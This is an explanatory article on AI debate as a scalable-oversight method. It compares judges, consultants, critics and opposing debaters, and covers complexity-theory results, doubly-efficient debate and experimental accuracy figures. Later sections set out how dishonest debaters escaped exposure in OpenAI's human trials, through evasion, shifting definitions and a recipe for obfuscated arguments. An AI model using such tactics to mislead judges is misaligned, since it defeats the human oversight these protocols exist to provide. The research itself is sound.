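# Who should expose false claims in AI debate: the judge or the opposing debater

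## What is an AI debate, and who in it can expose a false claim?

AI debate is a method for training and checking AI systems whose answers people cannot fully verify. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question before a judge, who knows less than they do and decides which of them wins. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has since become a standard subject in scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can reliably judge a stronger system's work. If one debater makes a false claim, the judge, a separate checker or the other debater has to catch it. The other debater has a reason to expose the claim, because doing so helps it win.

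Developers need such a method because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, the training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

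Mathematics already has examples. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers ten research-level problems that the company gave to an internal model. The company admits that it first thought the proof for the second problem was likely correct, then changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes AI proofs in which the crucial mistake is deep inside a tedious calculation. AI proofs are also growing in number. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which mathematicians still have to assess, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company withdrew three of them a day later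 because of a sign error.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others on sight without being able to do them, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to spot unaided, and a second AI system could point it out. But the reported flaw may itself be bogus, so a further system has to be able to answer the critic, and so on. In a debate, two systems carry on this exchange, answering each other until a person can decide.

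### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

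The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which had not occurred to the judge. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure after the second or third statement without knowing the fact that came next. The debaters follow a single line of dispute to a point that the judge can settle, so the judge does not hear everything relevant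 to the choice, such as what the beaches are like or whether Hawaii would be better.

The judge's verdict also serves as the reward in training. A single model can play both sides, as programs do when they learn Go by playing against themselves, and training reinforces the behaviour that won. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the other attacks it, and a weaker model judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the attacker receives 0.25. Human verdicts cost more than a model's, so Irving and colleagues propose training another model to predict them and using its predictions for most debates.

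Once training is over, the system can stop at the second step and give its answer. The hope is that a model that has repeatedly lost by making refutable claims will have stopped making them, which depends on a lie being easier to refute than to tell. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, Amodei and Irving offer debate as a way to get a training signal and say that nothing guarantees the debaters will arrive at correct statements. A wrong verdict during training does lasting damage because it rewards the argument that produced it.

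Most experiments so far skip the training. Researchers have existing models or people debate, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. In the second step of the original game, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, including the first one by Irving and colleagues, researchers instead make one debater defend a wrong answer to see whether the judge accepts it.

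### Finding, verifying and ruling

Exposing a false claim involves three jobs: finding the flaw by noticing that a particular statement is doubtful, verifying it by checking that the objection holds, and ruling on the answer. A teacher marking homework does all three together, but an AI debate can give the first job to one party and the last to another.

Suppose the judge is the traveller in the holiday example, who leaves in ten days and has no valid passport. An AI system recommends Bali, which is a bad recommendation for her.

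If she judges alone, she sees only the question and the answer. She has to think of the passport herself, look up how long it takes to get one, and then turn Bali down.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to debate. In consultancy, one system argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. A system arguing for a beach holiday can praise the beaches and has no reason to mention passports. If the judge asks about them, it can tell her that an expedited service exists and leave out how long the service takes. She must still find the flaws herself, now while the system argues for its answer. Anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

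She could instead have a critic, a second system that reads the recommendation and reports to her. A free critic may agree or disagree with the recommendation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a free critic, and in its set-up the critic and the system it examines can both win or both lose. A free critic can report the passport problem, and it could have endorsed the recommendation if the recommendation had been sound.

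A committed critic must argue against the answer, or gains only when the judge rejects it. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic is committed because it receives a reward of 1 − *r* when the solution receives *r*. One of the two sets of instructions they tried told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward stayed the same. This reward gives the critic a strong reason to look for the passport problem, but it would also give the critic a reason to complain about the rainy season if the traveller's papers were in order.

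In a full debate, the second system defends its own answer, and both sides can reply. Here the second system says that her passport will not arrive in time. The first system mentions the expedited service, and the second points out that this takes two weeks and she leaves in ten days. She then only has to check the expedited processing time.

| Arrangement | Who looks for the flaw | What the judge has to verify | Who rules |
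|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge | Whatever she thinks of checking | The judge |
| Consultancy | The judge, by questioning the consultant | The consultant's assurances | The judge |
| Free critic | The critic, which may report none | The critic's objection, or its agreement | The judge |
| Committed critic | The critic, which gains only by objecting | An objection that may come even when the answer is sound | The judge |
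| Full debate | Each debater, in the other's case | The point still in dispute at the end | The judge |

The last column is the same in every row because the judge always gives the verdict. (A moderator at a debate between people has a different role, since they preside without ruling.) An opponent can expose a false claim, but the judge may miss the objection, misunderstand it or prefer the reply. Designers therefore disagree about who should search for false claims, and about how much the judge must still check once somebody else has searched. On the second point, Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges who treat a critic's words as a claim to verify from judges who treat them as testimony to summarise. A judge who only summarises still gives the verdict formally, but the critic has in effect decided it.

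### What the judge can see

How far a judge can verify anything depends on what she has in front of her. Experiments come in two kinds.

With hidden evidence, the debaters can read material that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues recommended this as a stand-in for AI systems more able than people, which hardly existed in 2018. It was easier to build a debater that knew more than the judge than one that thought better. In their small demonstration, the debaters saw a complete handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels the debaters chose to reveal.

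Michael and colleagues did the same with text. Their human debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters on average, which the judge never saw. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation that the software verified as word for word, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of a typical story. The judge could trust that a verified quotation was genuine, but she could not read the sentence after it. If that sentence changed the meaning, only the opponent could quote it in reply.

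With shared evidence, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able to work with it. Elasky and colleagues use programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, and their judge, a weaker model than the debaters, has both the problem and the proposed answer. The opponent has no extra evidence to reveal, so if it helps at all, it does so by pointing the judge to the right line of code or supplying an input on which the program fails.

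The two settings test different things. Elasky and colleagues caution that success with hidden evidence may show only that opponents are good at retrieving passages. A system far more capable than its supervisor would probably have both advantages, so neither setting covers the whole problem that debate is supposed to solve.

### Accuracy compared with what?

An arrangement is usually measured by the share of questions the judge gets right, but that figure means little without a comparison. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports hidden-evidence experiments in which human judges chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50%. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers got 60%, presumably because the wording gives something away. Those who dealt with a single consultant got 78%, and those who read debates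 between AI models got 88%. Hearing one well-informed advocate therefore added 18 points, and adding an opponent added another 10. When AI models did the judging, they got 48% with only the question and answers, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate, so the opponent accounted for 22 of the 28 points gained. Debates and consultancies had the same total of 900 words, so the extra points do not come from extra text.

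Comparisons with consultancy need care because the judge's score can depend on how often the consultant is right. If the consultant is right nine times in ten, a judge who always agrees with it scores 90% without judging anything. Michael and colleagues therefore gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend exactly half the time, so that blind agreement earns 50%, the same as a coin toss. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF. But it makes the consultant an artificially bad adviser, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate may beat consultancy for that reason alone. They regard an improvement on the unaided judge as stronger evidence for debate.

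A fairer consultant would pick its own answer. In the 2024 experiments the model's own choice was right between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the type of task, and so the reward for blind agreement comes back. Elasky and colleagues deal with this by changing the measure. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they compute an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the judge's verdicts of that kind are right) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve that verdict receive it):

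F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then average the two scores to get the macro-F1. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 70%, but her F1 is 0.82 on the correct answers and 0 on the incorrect ones, for an average of 0.41. A second judge catches 20 of the 30 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10 good ones. Her accuracy is 80%, only ten points higher, but her average is 0.76. Macro-F1 suits the purpose because a judge who accepts wrong answers teaches the model to use flawed reasoning, whereas one who rejects a good answer only withholds a reward.

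Human judges also bring their own opinions to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They asked the judges for an answer before and after three rounds of debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Comparing only the final score with the 50% expected from guessing would understate this 16-point gain. When a consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

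## Why leave the search for false claims to the opponent?

An opponent is better placed than the judge to find false claims, because it is about as capable as the debater it faces. That is enough only if lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They do not prove it, but treat it as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

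Irving and colleagues are optimistic because a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent can see. In a game they describe, two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each player may reveal a single pixel. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle covers the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. Bob now needs another lie that fits the surrounding picture, and the argument continues until they disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they played it only informally.

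If the central claim holds, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, that training can get close to this strategy, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as ones trained without safety measures.

### A debater caught in a lie loses

In a debating competition, a speaker loses marks for leaving an opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues propose that an AI debater should instead need to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments to win, however many the opponent made. They also suggest telling the judge to punish a misleading statement with a loss once the other side has exposed it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

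The rule keeps debates short. If Alice gives ten arguments, Bob picks the weakest and the rest of the debate is about that one. It also makes padding risky, because each extra argument gives Bob another target.

Human judges may find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one is misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the moving one. The rule also works poorly for a case built from many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

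### Adding up 1,024 numbers

The opponent can save the judge a lot of work in checking a long sum. Suppose Alice says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,210, when the true total is 51,200. The judge can look up any number in the list and add two numbers, but she doesn't have time to do all 1,023 additions.

In the first round, Alice has to give a total for each half of the list, and she gives 25,650 for the first 512 numbers and 25,560 for the rest. The judge adds these and gets 51,210, which matches the claim. Bob has added up the whole list and knows that the first half comes to 25,640, so he calls Alice's total for that half false. In the second round, Alice divides 25,650 between two blocks of 256 numbers, the judge adds the two figures, and Bob names the block with the false total. The disputed block shrinks to 128 numbers, then 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. After the tenth round it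 is a single number, which Alice has said is 57. The judge looks it up and finds 47, so Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up.

Alice cannot hide a false total by choosing the figures for its two halves carefully. If the halves do not add up to the total, the judge will notice. If they do add up, at least one of them must be false. Alice can spread the error over both halves, but then Bob can challenge either one. Bob also cannot win by attacking a true total, because Alice can answer with true figures at every step, and the look-up will confirm the last one.

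The saving grows with the list. For 1,048,576 numbers the judge needs 20 additions, against more than a million on her own.

However, the judge has looked at only one number in the list. She knows that Alice's total is wrong but not what the right total is, and she relied on Bob to lead her to the error. If only one number is wrong and Bob picks a half at random each time, he reaches that number in one debate out of 1,024 on average. In the other 1,023, the judge checks a number that Alice reported correctly, and Alice's lie goes undetected. The method therefore depends on the opponent being able to locate the error, and with obfuscated arguments the opponent knows only that one exists.

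### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues make the general case with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. They then ask which questions such a judge can settle with different kinds of help.

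| Who helps the judge | What she can settle | Class of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | What she can work out herself | P | Adding up a short list |
| One adviser, who proposes an answer | What she can check once she sees the answer | NP | A completed sudoku |
| Two opponents, with one statement each | Whether a proposal survives every possible reply | Σ₂P | The best of many holiday destinations, if she can compare any two |
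| Two opponents, with many turns | Anything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE | Which side wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves |

The third row shows what the opponent adds. In symbols, the question is whether

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, whether there is a statement x such that the judge H accepts it on question q whatever reply y the opponent makes. A single adviser can recommend Bali, and the judge has no way of knowing whether somewhere better exists. With an opponent, she only has to compare Bali with the one alternative that the opponent puts forward. If a better destination exists, the opponent wins by naming it, so the only safe opening is the best destination. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Most computer scientists believe that P, NP and PSPACE are successively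 larger classes, but nobody has proved it.

The paper's own example of a PSPACE problem is counting the primes below a large number. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the best method the paper cites would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. In a debate, Alice states the count and Bob picks the false half, as with the sum. After 100 rounds, the judge tests whether a single number is prime.

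Proofs can work in a similar way. Irving and colleagues imagine one that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow the dispute to one logical inference that the judge can check even though she does not know all the terms in it. If this complaint fails, Alice cannot move on to another lemma, because she claimed that this was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and leave open whether people can reliably check statements containing words they do not understand.

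The PSPACE result depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and the judge, though slow, must never make a mistake within her limits. Carro and colleagues cite later theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real machine learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

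The judge must also let a claim stand when nobody disputes it. In the sum, Alice's total for the last 512 numbers stands because Bob does not challenge it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies a simpler game in which each argument reveals one fact. If the answer is "yes" only when every fact on a list holds, the debate may need as many rounds as there are facts. The paper also describes questions on which the outcome stays uncertain until the end. On these questions, a dishonest debater can prolong the argument until the judge runs out of patience and falls back on her first impression.

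### Doubly-efficient debate

Because the 2018 theorem assumes unlimited computing power, a debate could satisfy it even if the honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution. No language model can do that, so an honest model might have no practical way to win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set out to remove this assumption. Let T be the number of steps needed to solve the problem without having to convince anyone. They require the honest debater to win with an effort of about T log T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If T is a million, T log T is about 20 million, so on this rough count winning takes about twenty times as much work as finding the answer. They also require that the number of human judgments not grow with T. According to a comparison added in the conference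 version (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the 2018 scheme put no limit on the honest debater's effort and let the number of judgments grow as a power of T. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the two new limits, one on the honest debater's work and one on the judge's.

The main device is cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced into AI debate in 2020. In the earlier sum example, Alice now writes out all 1,023 additions as a running total instead of giving two halves at a time. Bob points to one line and says it is wrong. The judge checks only that line, so she does one addition instead of the ten that halving needed. To prevent Alice from changing her story to suit the challenge, the rules allow questions to separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate. With a language model, this can mean asking the same model again with the earlier messages removed.

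Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider larger tasks, such as drafting a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Paying experts to read a whole contract for every training example would be too expensive. In the proposed scheme, one model drafts the contract and justifies it, another looks for a faulty passage, and a person reads only a small, fixed number of sentences.

People do not always agree about such passages, and one person may answer differently on different days. The 2018 scheme did not handle chance well. In a long simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose events that are each plausible but add up to an extremely unlikely outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the human answer to each question as probabilistic. In their example, a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn must exclude studies with clear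 methodological flaws. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would say it has such a flaw. If Bob challenges the estimate, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

The honest side now wins with a probability of at least 60%, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this. The number of human judgments depends on a quantity K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in human opinion. If every probability moves by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" moves by less than K points. The number of judgments grows with K², so it stays fixed as the task gets longer only if K also stays fixed. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the task's length, T, and debate no longer reduces the number of human judgments needed.

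A fixed number of human answers can also be large. With K = 1, the formula in the 2023 paper gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question, if its logarithm is the natural one. Small errors at many steps could add up, so the judge has to detect an error of one part in 600 in Alice's estimate. A few hundred raters could distinguish 75% from 60%, but that would not satisfy the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the theorem by computer, with different constants, and advise readers to trust those constants. The theorem establishes how the number of answers grows, but anyone planning a budget would need much better constants.

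The theorem has other conditions too. People must be able to check the reasoning in full, given enough time. The debaters must predict human judgments very accurately, because they cannot consult a person at every step. Human answers may vary randomly, but the theorem does not cover questions that people reliably get wrong, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem. They also want the debate to continue after training, which the 2018 scheme did not require. No human judge would take part, and a user would trust the first model's output as long as the second reports no flaw.

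### Could one adviser do the same job?

A judge who can ask random follow-up questions can settle the same range of problems with one untrusted adviser as with two opposing debaters, although the table above may make an opponent look indispensable. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that an adviser with unlimited computing power can convince such a judge of any true answer in PSPACE, and that a false answer will almost certainly fail.

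Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that such proofs need an exact mathematical definition of the task. A human judgment about whether a study is flawed has no such definition. Theorists treat it as an oracle, a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. When a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle, Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general, and neither does the related result that a judge can check a suitably encoded proof by reading three of its bits, chosen at random. Making two debaters compete restores efficient checking. This is the strongest theoretical reason for having an opponent, because developers most want to supervise matters of human judgment.

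The advantage of competition between debaters may be smaller than the 2023 paper suggests. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols with only one adviser for computations that consult an oracle.

### How little the judge has to read

Most of this theory treats the judge's attention as the scarce resource. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the aim of debate as solving broad classes of problems with few queries to human judgment. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure, the number of bits (single 0s and 1s) the judge must read from the question and the debate record. They define a problem's Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that suffices.

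To find an upper limit, they picture a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, then the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of about a million gates, that comes to 23 bits. By the main theorem, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE (or a slightly larger class that allows some fixed advice for each size of question) by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size. No problem outside that class can be settled this way. She can hardly do better, because an answer that depends on all n bits of the question requires her to read at least log₂ n of them. Choosing what to read at random barely lowers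 this minimum.

The paper concludes that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. That figure is closer to the minimum than to a guaranteed upper limit. If the number of gates in the circuit is the square of the question's size, the formula gives about 43 queries. The difference hardly matters for the judge, because reading 43 bits is still trivial.

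The amount of work the debaters must do matters more. Debate Query Complexity does not count the work of writing a million gate values or finding the wrong one, and the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the query count stays low when the debaters are limited, or whether debates between real language models behave this way. A query here also means reading one bit, whereas in doubly-efficient debate it means asking a person for a judgment, which can take far longer.

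### What can a sensible judge learn early in training?

These theorems describe debaters that already play well, but training first has to produce them. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, abramdemski (2020) argued that a judge who simply rules for the side she finds more likely to be right would give poor guidance.

If the debaters in the sum example cannot yet add reliably, Alice's totals for the two halves may be wrong, and so may Bob's objections. Even if Bob does catch Alice in an error, that is little evidence that his own total is right. A sensible judge therefore learns little from the exchange and relies mostly on her first impression. A debater that has begun to break its total into halves will win no more often than one that has not, so training does little to reinforce this behavior.

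If training succeeds, the difficulty returns in another form. Suppose Alice answers first and has almost always been right. The judge comes to trust her and assume that Bob's objections are false, so Alice can safely start lying. Irving and colleagues had worried about a similar cycle, in which honest debaters no longer encounter lies and forget how to point them out, so lying works again for a while.

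The rule that a debater caught in a lie loses rewards Bob for exposing an error, however weak his own answer is, but it can also reward debaters for refusing to explain their answers. In abramdemski's example, one debater says that a sum is 92 and refuses to explain, while the other says that it is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The second debater has made three claims that the judge could find false, and the first has made only one, which she cannot check. Breaking the sum down helps the judge but puts the second debater at greater risk of being caught in an error and losing.

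Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, answered that the judge should consider how much of the debate is left. If no turns are left, she uses her own best guess. If turns are left and neither debater has challenged the other, she assumes that each could have defended its statements in the remaining time. When the debaters disagree about a statement, the rest of the debate is about that statement and decides the winner. A debater that supports its answer then beats one that refuses to, because an unsupported "92" earns no credit.

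On this view the judge's trust can grow in stages, starting with the simplest claims. From the start of training she can look up a single number, so a short debate about the sum of two numbers gives a useful signal. Once the debaters handle two numbers well, she can give some weight to an unchallenged claim about two numbers in a debate about four. Christiano conceded that the judge's assumption is false at the start of training, and called how much she may infer from an unchallenged claim an open research question.

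Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the forum, would still have the judge give an honest opinion, but would add other training data. Developers could first train the debaters on debates between people. They could also use yes-or-no questions and assign the sides in advance, so that the judge cannot favour whoever spoke first. abramdemski agreed that assigning sides greatly reduced the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise start from pretrained language models, which already know a lot about how people judge. This seems the best reply for most practical purposes, since nobody now has to train a debater from scratch. The objection still applies to the questions people most need help with, which are at the edge of what the debaters can do, where their claims and rebuttals are again unreliable.

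In a follow-up post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the same critic proposed different scores. A debater would gain one point for refuting the previous argument and lose two if the opponent refuted its own, so that a beaten debater would rather concede than keep defending a bad argument. Rohin Shah, a researcher commenting on the post, pointed out that no scoring rule can distinguish an honest debater from a dishonest one if, for every argument, true or false, there is some rebuttal the judge would find convincing. The critic acknowledged that the scheme's supposed advantage depended on rather strange assumptions.

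Shah suggested letting the judge answer "I don't know", in which case the debaters would either share the reward or receive none. Early in training, a judge who cannot make sense of a debate would then not have to reward one side more or less at random. Shah thought this would also restore the power of a single round, since the judge could decline to accept an answer she cannot verify. The critic replied that a judge does not always know when she is unable to evaluate an answer. Suppose an AI system proposes a route for a travelling salesman, and the judge approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance, yet never says "I don't know" because she feels sure.

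Whether debaters get no reward or share it when the judge is confused also affects what they choose to point out. The follow-up post quotes a warning from Vojtěch Kovařík, who also works on the theory of debate, about flaws that are fatal but hard to explain. Suppose Bob has an even chance of winning. Pointing out such a flaw would confuse the judge one time in ten and otherwise raise his chance to 55%. If both debaters lose when she is confused, Bob's chance of a reward falls to 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, so he does better by keeping quiet. If they share the reward instead, he can expect 54.5% of it and will speak up.

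Sharing has its own drawback, because a debater about to lose can gain by confusing the judge. Irving and colleagues face a similar problem with debaters that admit they do not know the answer, and they would reward this admission only if the debater can defend it against the opponent. In their example, Alice says that a game will last too long to settle within 100 moves. She and Bob then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim of ignorance fails.

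## When can an opponent fail to expose a false claim?

The theory of debate assumes that an honest debater can find the false step in a dishonest argument and get the judge to look at it. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested this with people in every role, and dishonest debaters often avoided exposure. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* which tricks worked and how the team changed the rules in response.

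### OpenAI's debates between people

In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued over it before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. They need little mathematics but depend on concepts that confuse most people. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

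The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. It chose such a high target because, in theory, honesty has a systematic advantage, and a small gain over some baseline would not demonstrate that advantage.

At first the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters. The team planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge the results, but the workers tended to rush. The team then found better judges and let them talk to the debaters, but the debates were still unreliable, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. After that, the team ran most debates internally, looked for tricks that worked and rewrote the rules to block them, so its evidence is more a record of failures and fixes than a measurement.

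Dishonest debaters escaped exposure mainly by being evasive. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying density" meant and added a question of their own. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed a reply.

The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds with a fixed form.

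1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each concedes or contests the objections to their own argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The debate ends when no contested objection is left or the rounds run out. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

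This makes it much harder to change the subject. In its tests, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so the rules had to work even in that case.

A dishonest debater could also mislead the judge without saying anything false, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making true claims within that framework. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack such a case than when they presented their own, so both sides now write their arguments at the same time and both can attack. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a later rule that adds to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. If Alice's claims are all true but together give a false impression, Bob can make that question the subject of the next round.

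Two smaller repairs concern the scoring. A debater could prolong a debate forever by returning to the same question whenever it controlled the choice of subject, so choosing the subject now slightly lowers a debater's score. The scoring also rewarded overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure is closer to the actual outcome wins each time, Alice wins 98 times in 100. The team therefore switched to a score based on the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. With logarithmic scoring, Alice gains about 0.02 points on Bob in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 points to him in each of the other two, so Bob finishes well ahead.

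### Cross-examination

Fixed rounds also made it easier to see how a dishonest debater can exploit vague terms. Debaters can't define their terms properly in 250 characters, so a dishonest one can decide later what its terms meant.

Suppose an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. Alice says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air.

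| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the tub overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

Alice needs a "yes" in both columns, and neither meaning gives her both. But if Bob attacks the claim about displacement, she can say she meant the ice alone, and if he attacks the claim about overflow, she can say she meant the ice and the air. Bob can try to explain the switch to the judge, but in the team's experience this did not work reliably.

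Cross-examination makes Alice choose a meaning before she knows which claim Bob will attack.

1. The system saves a copy of Alice at the moment she makes her statement.
2. Later, Bob asks this copy a question of up to 200 characters, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
3. The copy answers, knowing only what Alice knew when she made the statement.
4. Bob may ask several times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
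5. He attacks whichever claim the answer makes false.

The copy cannot adapt its answer to Bob's attack because it has not seen the attack. If it says it meant the ice alone, Bob attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says it meant the ice and the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it answers inconsistently, he shows the judge the contradiction. If it refuses to commit itself, he can quote the refusal when Alice later tries to rely on the claim.

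Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination helped in several practical examples. It also strengthens the theoretical result. With cross-examination and debaters who have unlimited computing power, the judge can settle the problems in NEXP, which contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team designed substitutes for a saved copy. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may go back to the earlier statement it concerns and replay the debate from there. In another, which the team had not yet tried, each side has two members. Alice's partner sees the debate only up to her statement and answers the same question she does. Bob's partner then guesses which answer is Alice's, and Bob's side wins the debate if the guess is correct. A reader objected that any side with less than an even chance of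 winning would demand this test, since a blind guess is right half the time.

Training may also be difficult. A debater does best when its copies agree with one another and its opponent cannot predict them, but the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this game has no stable solution.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Cross-examination can make Alice commit to one meaning, but Bob must still know which of her claims is false. Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe. As the honest debater, she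 was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not say where the mistake was.

An opponent can fail to expose a false claim when it is supported by what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. They give a recipe for making one. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, only the first claim is false, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. Alice then supports each claim with two more, built in the same way from new statements. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

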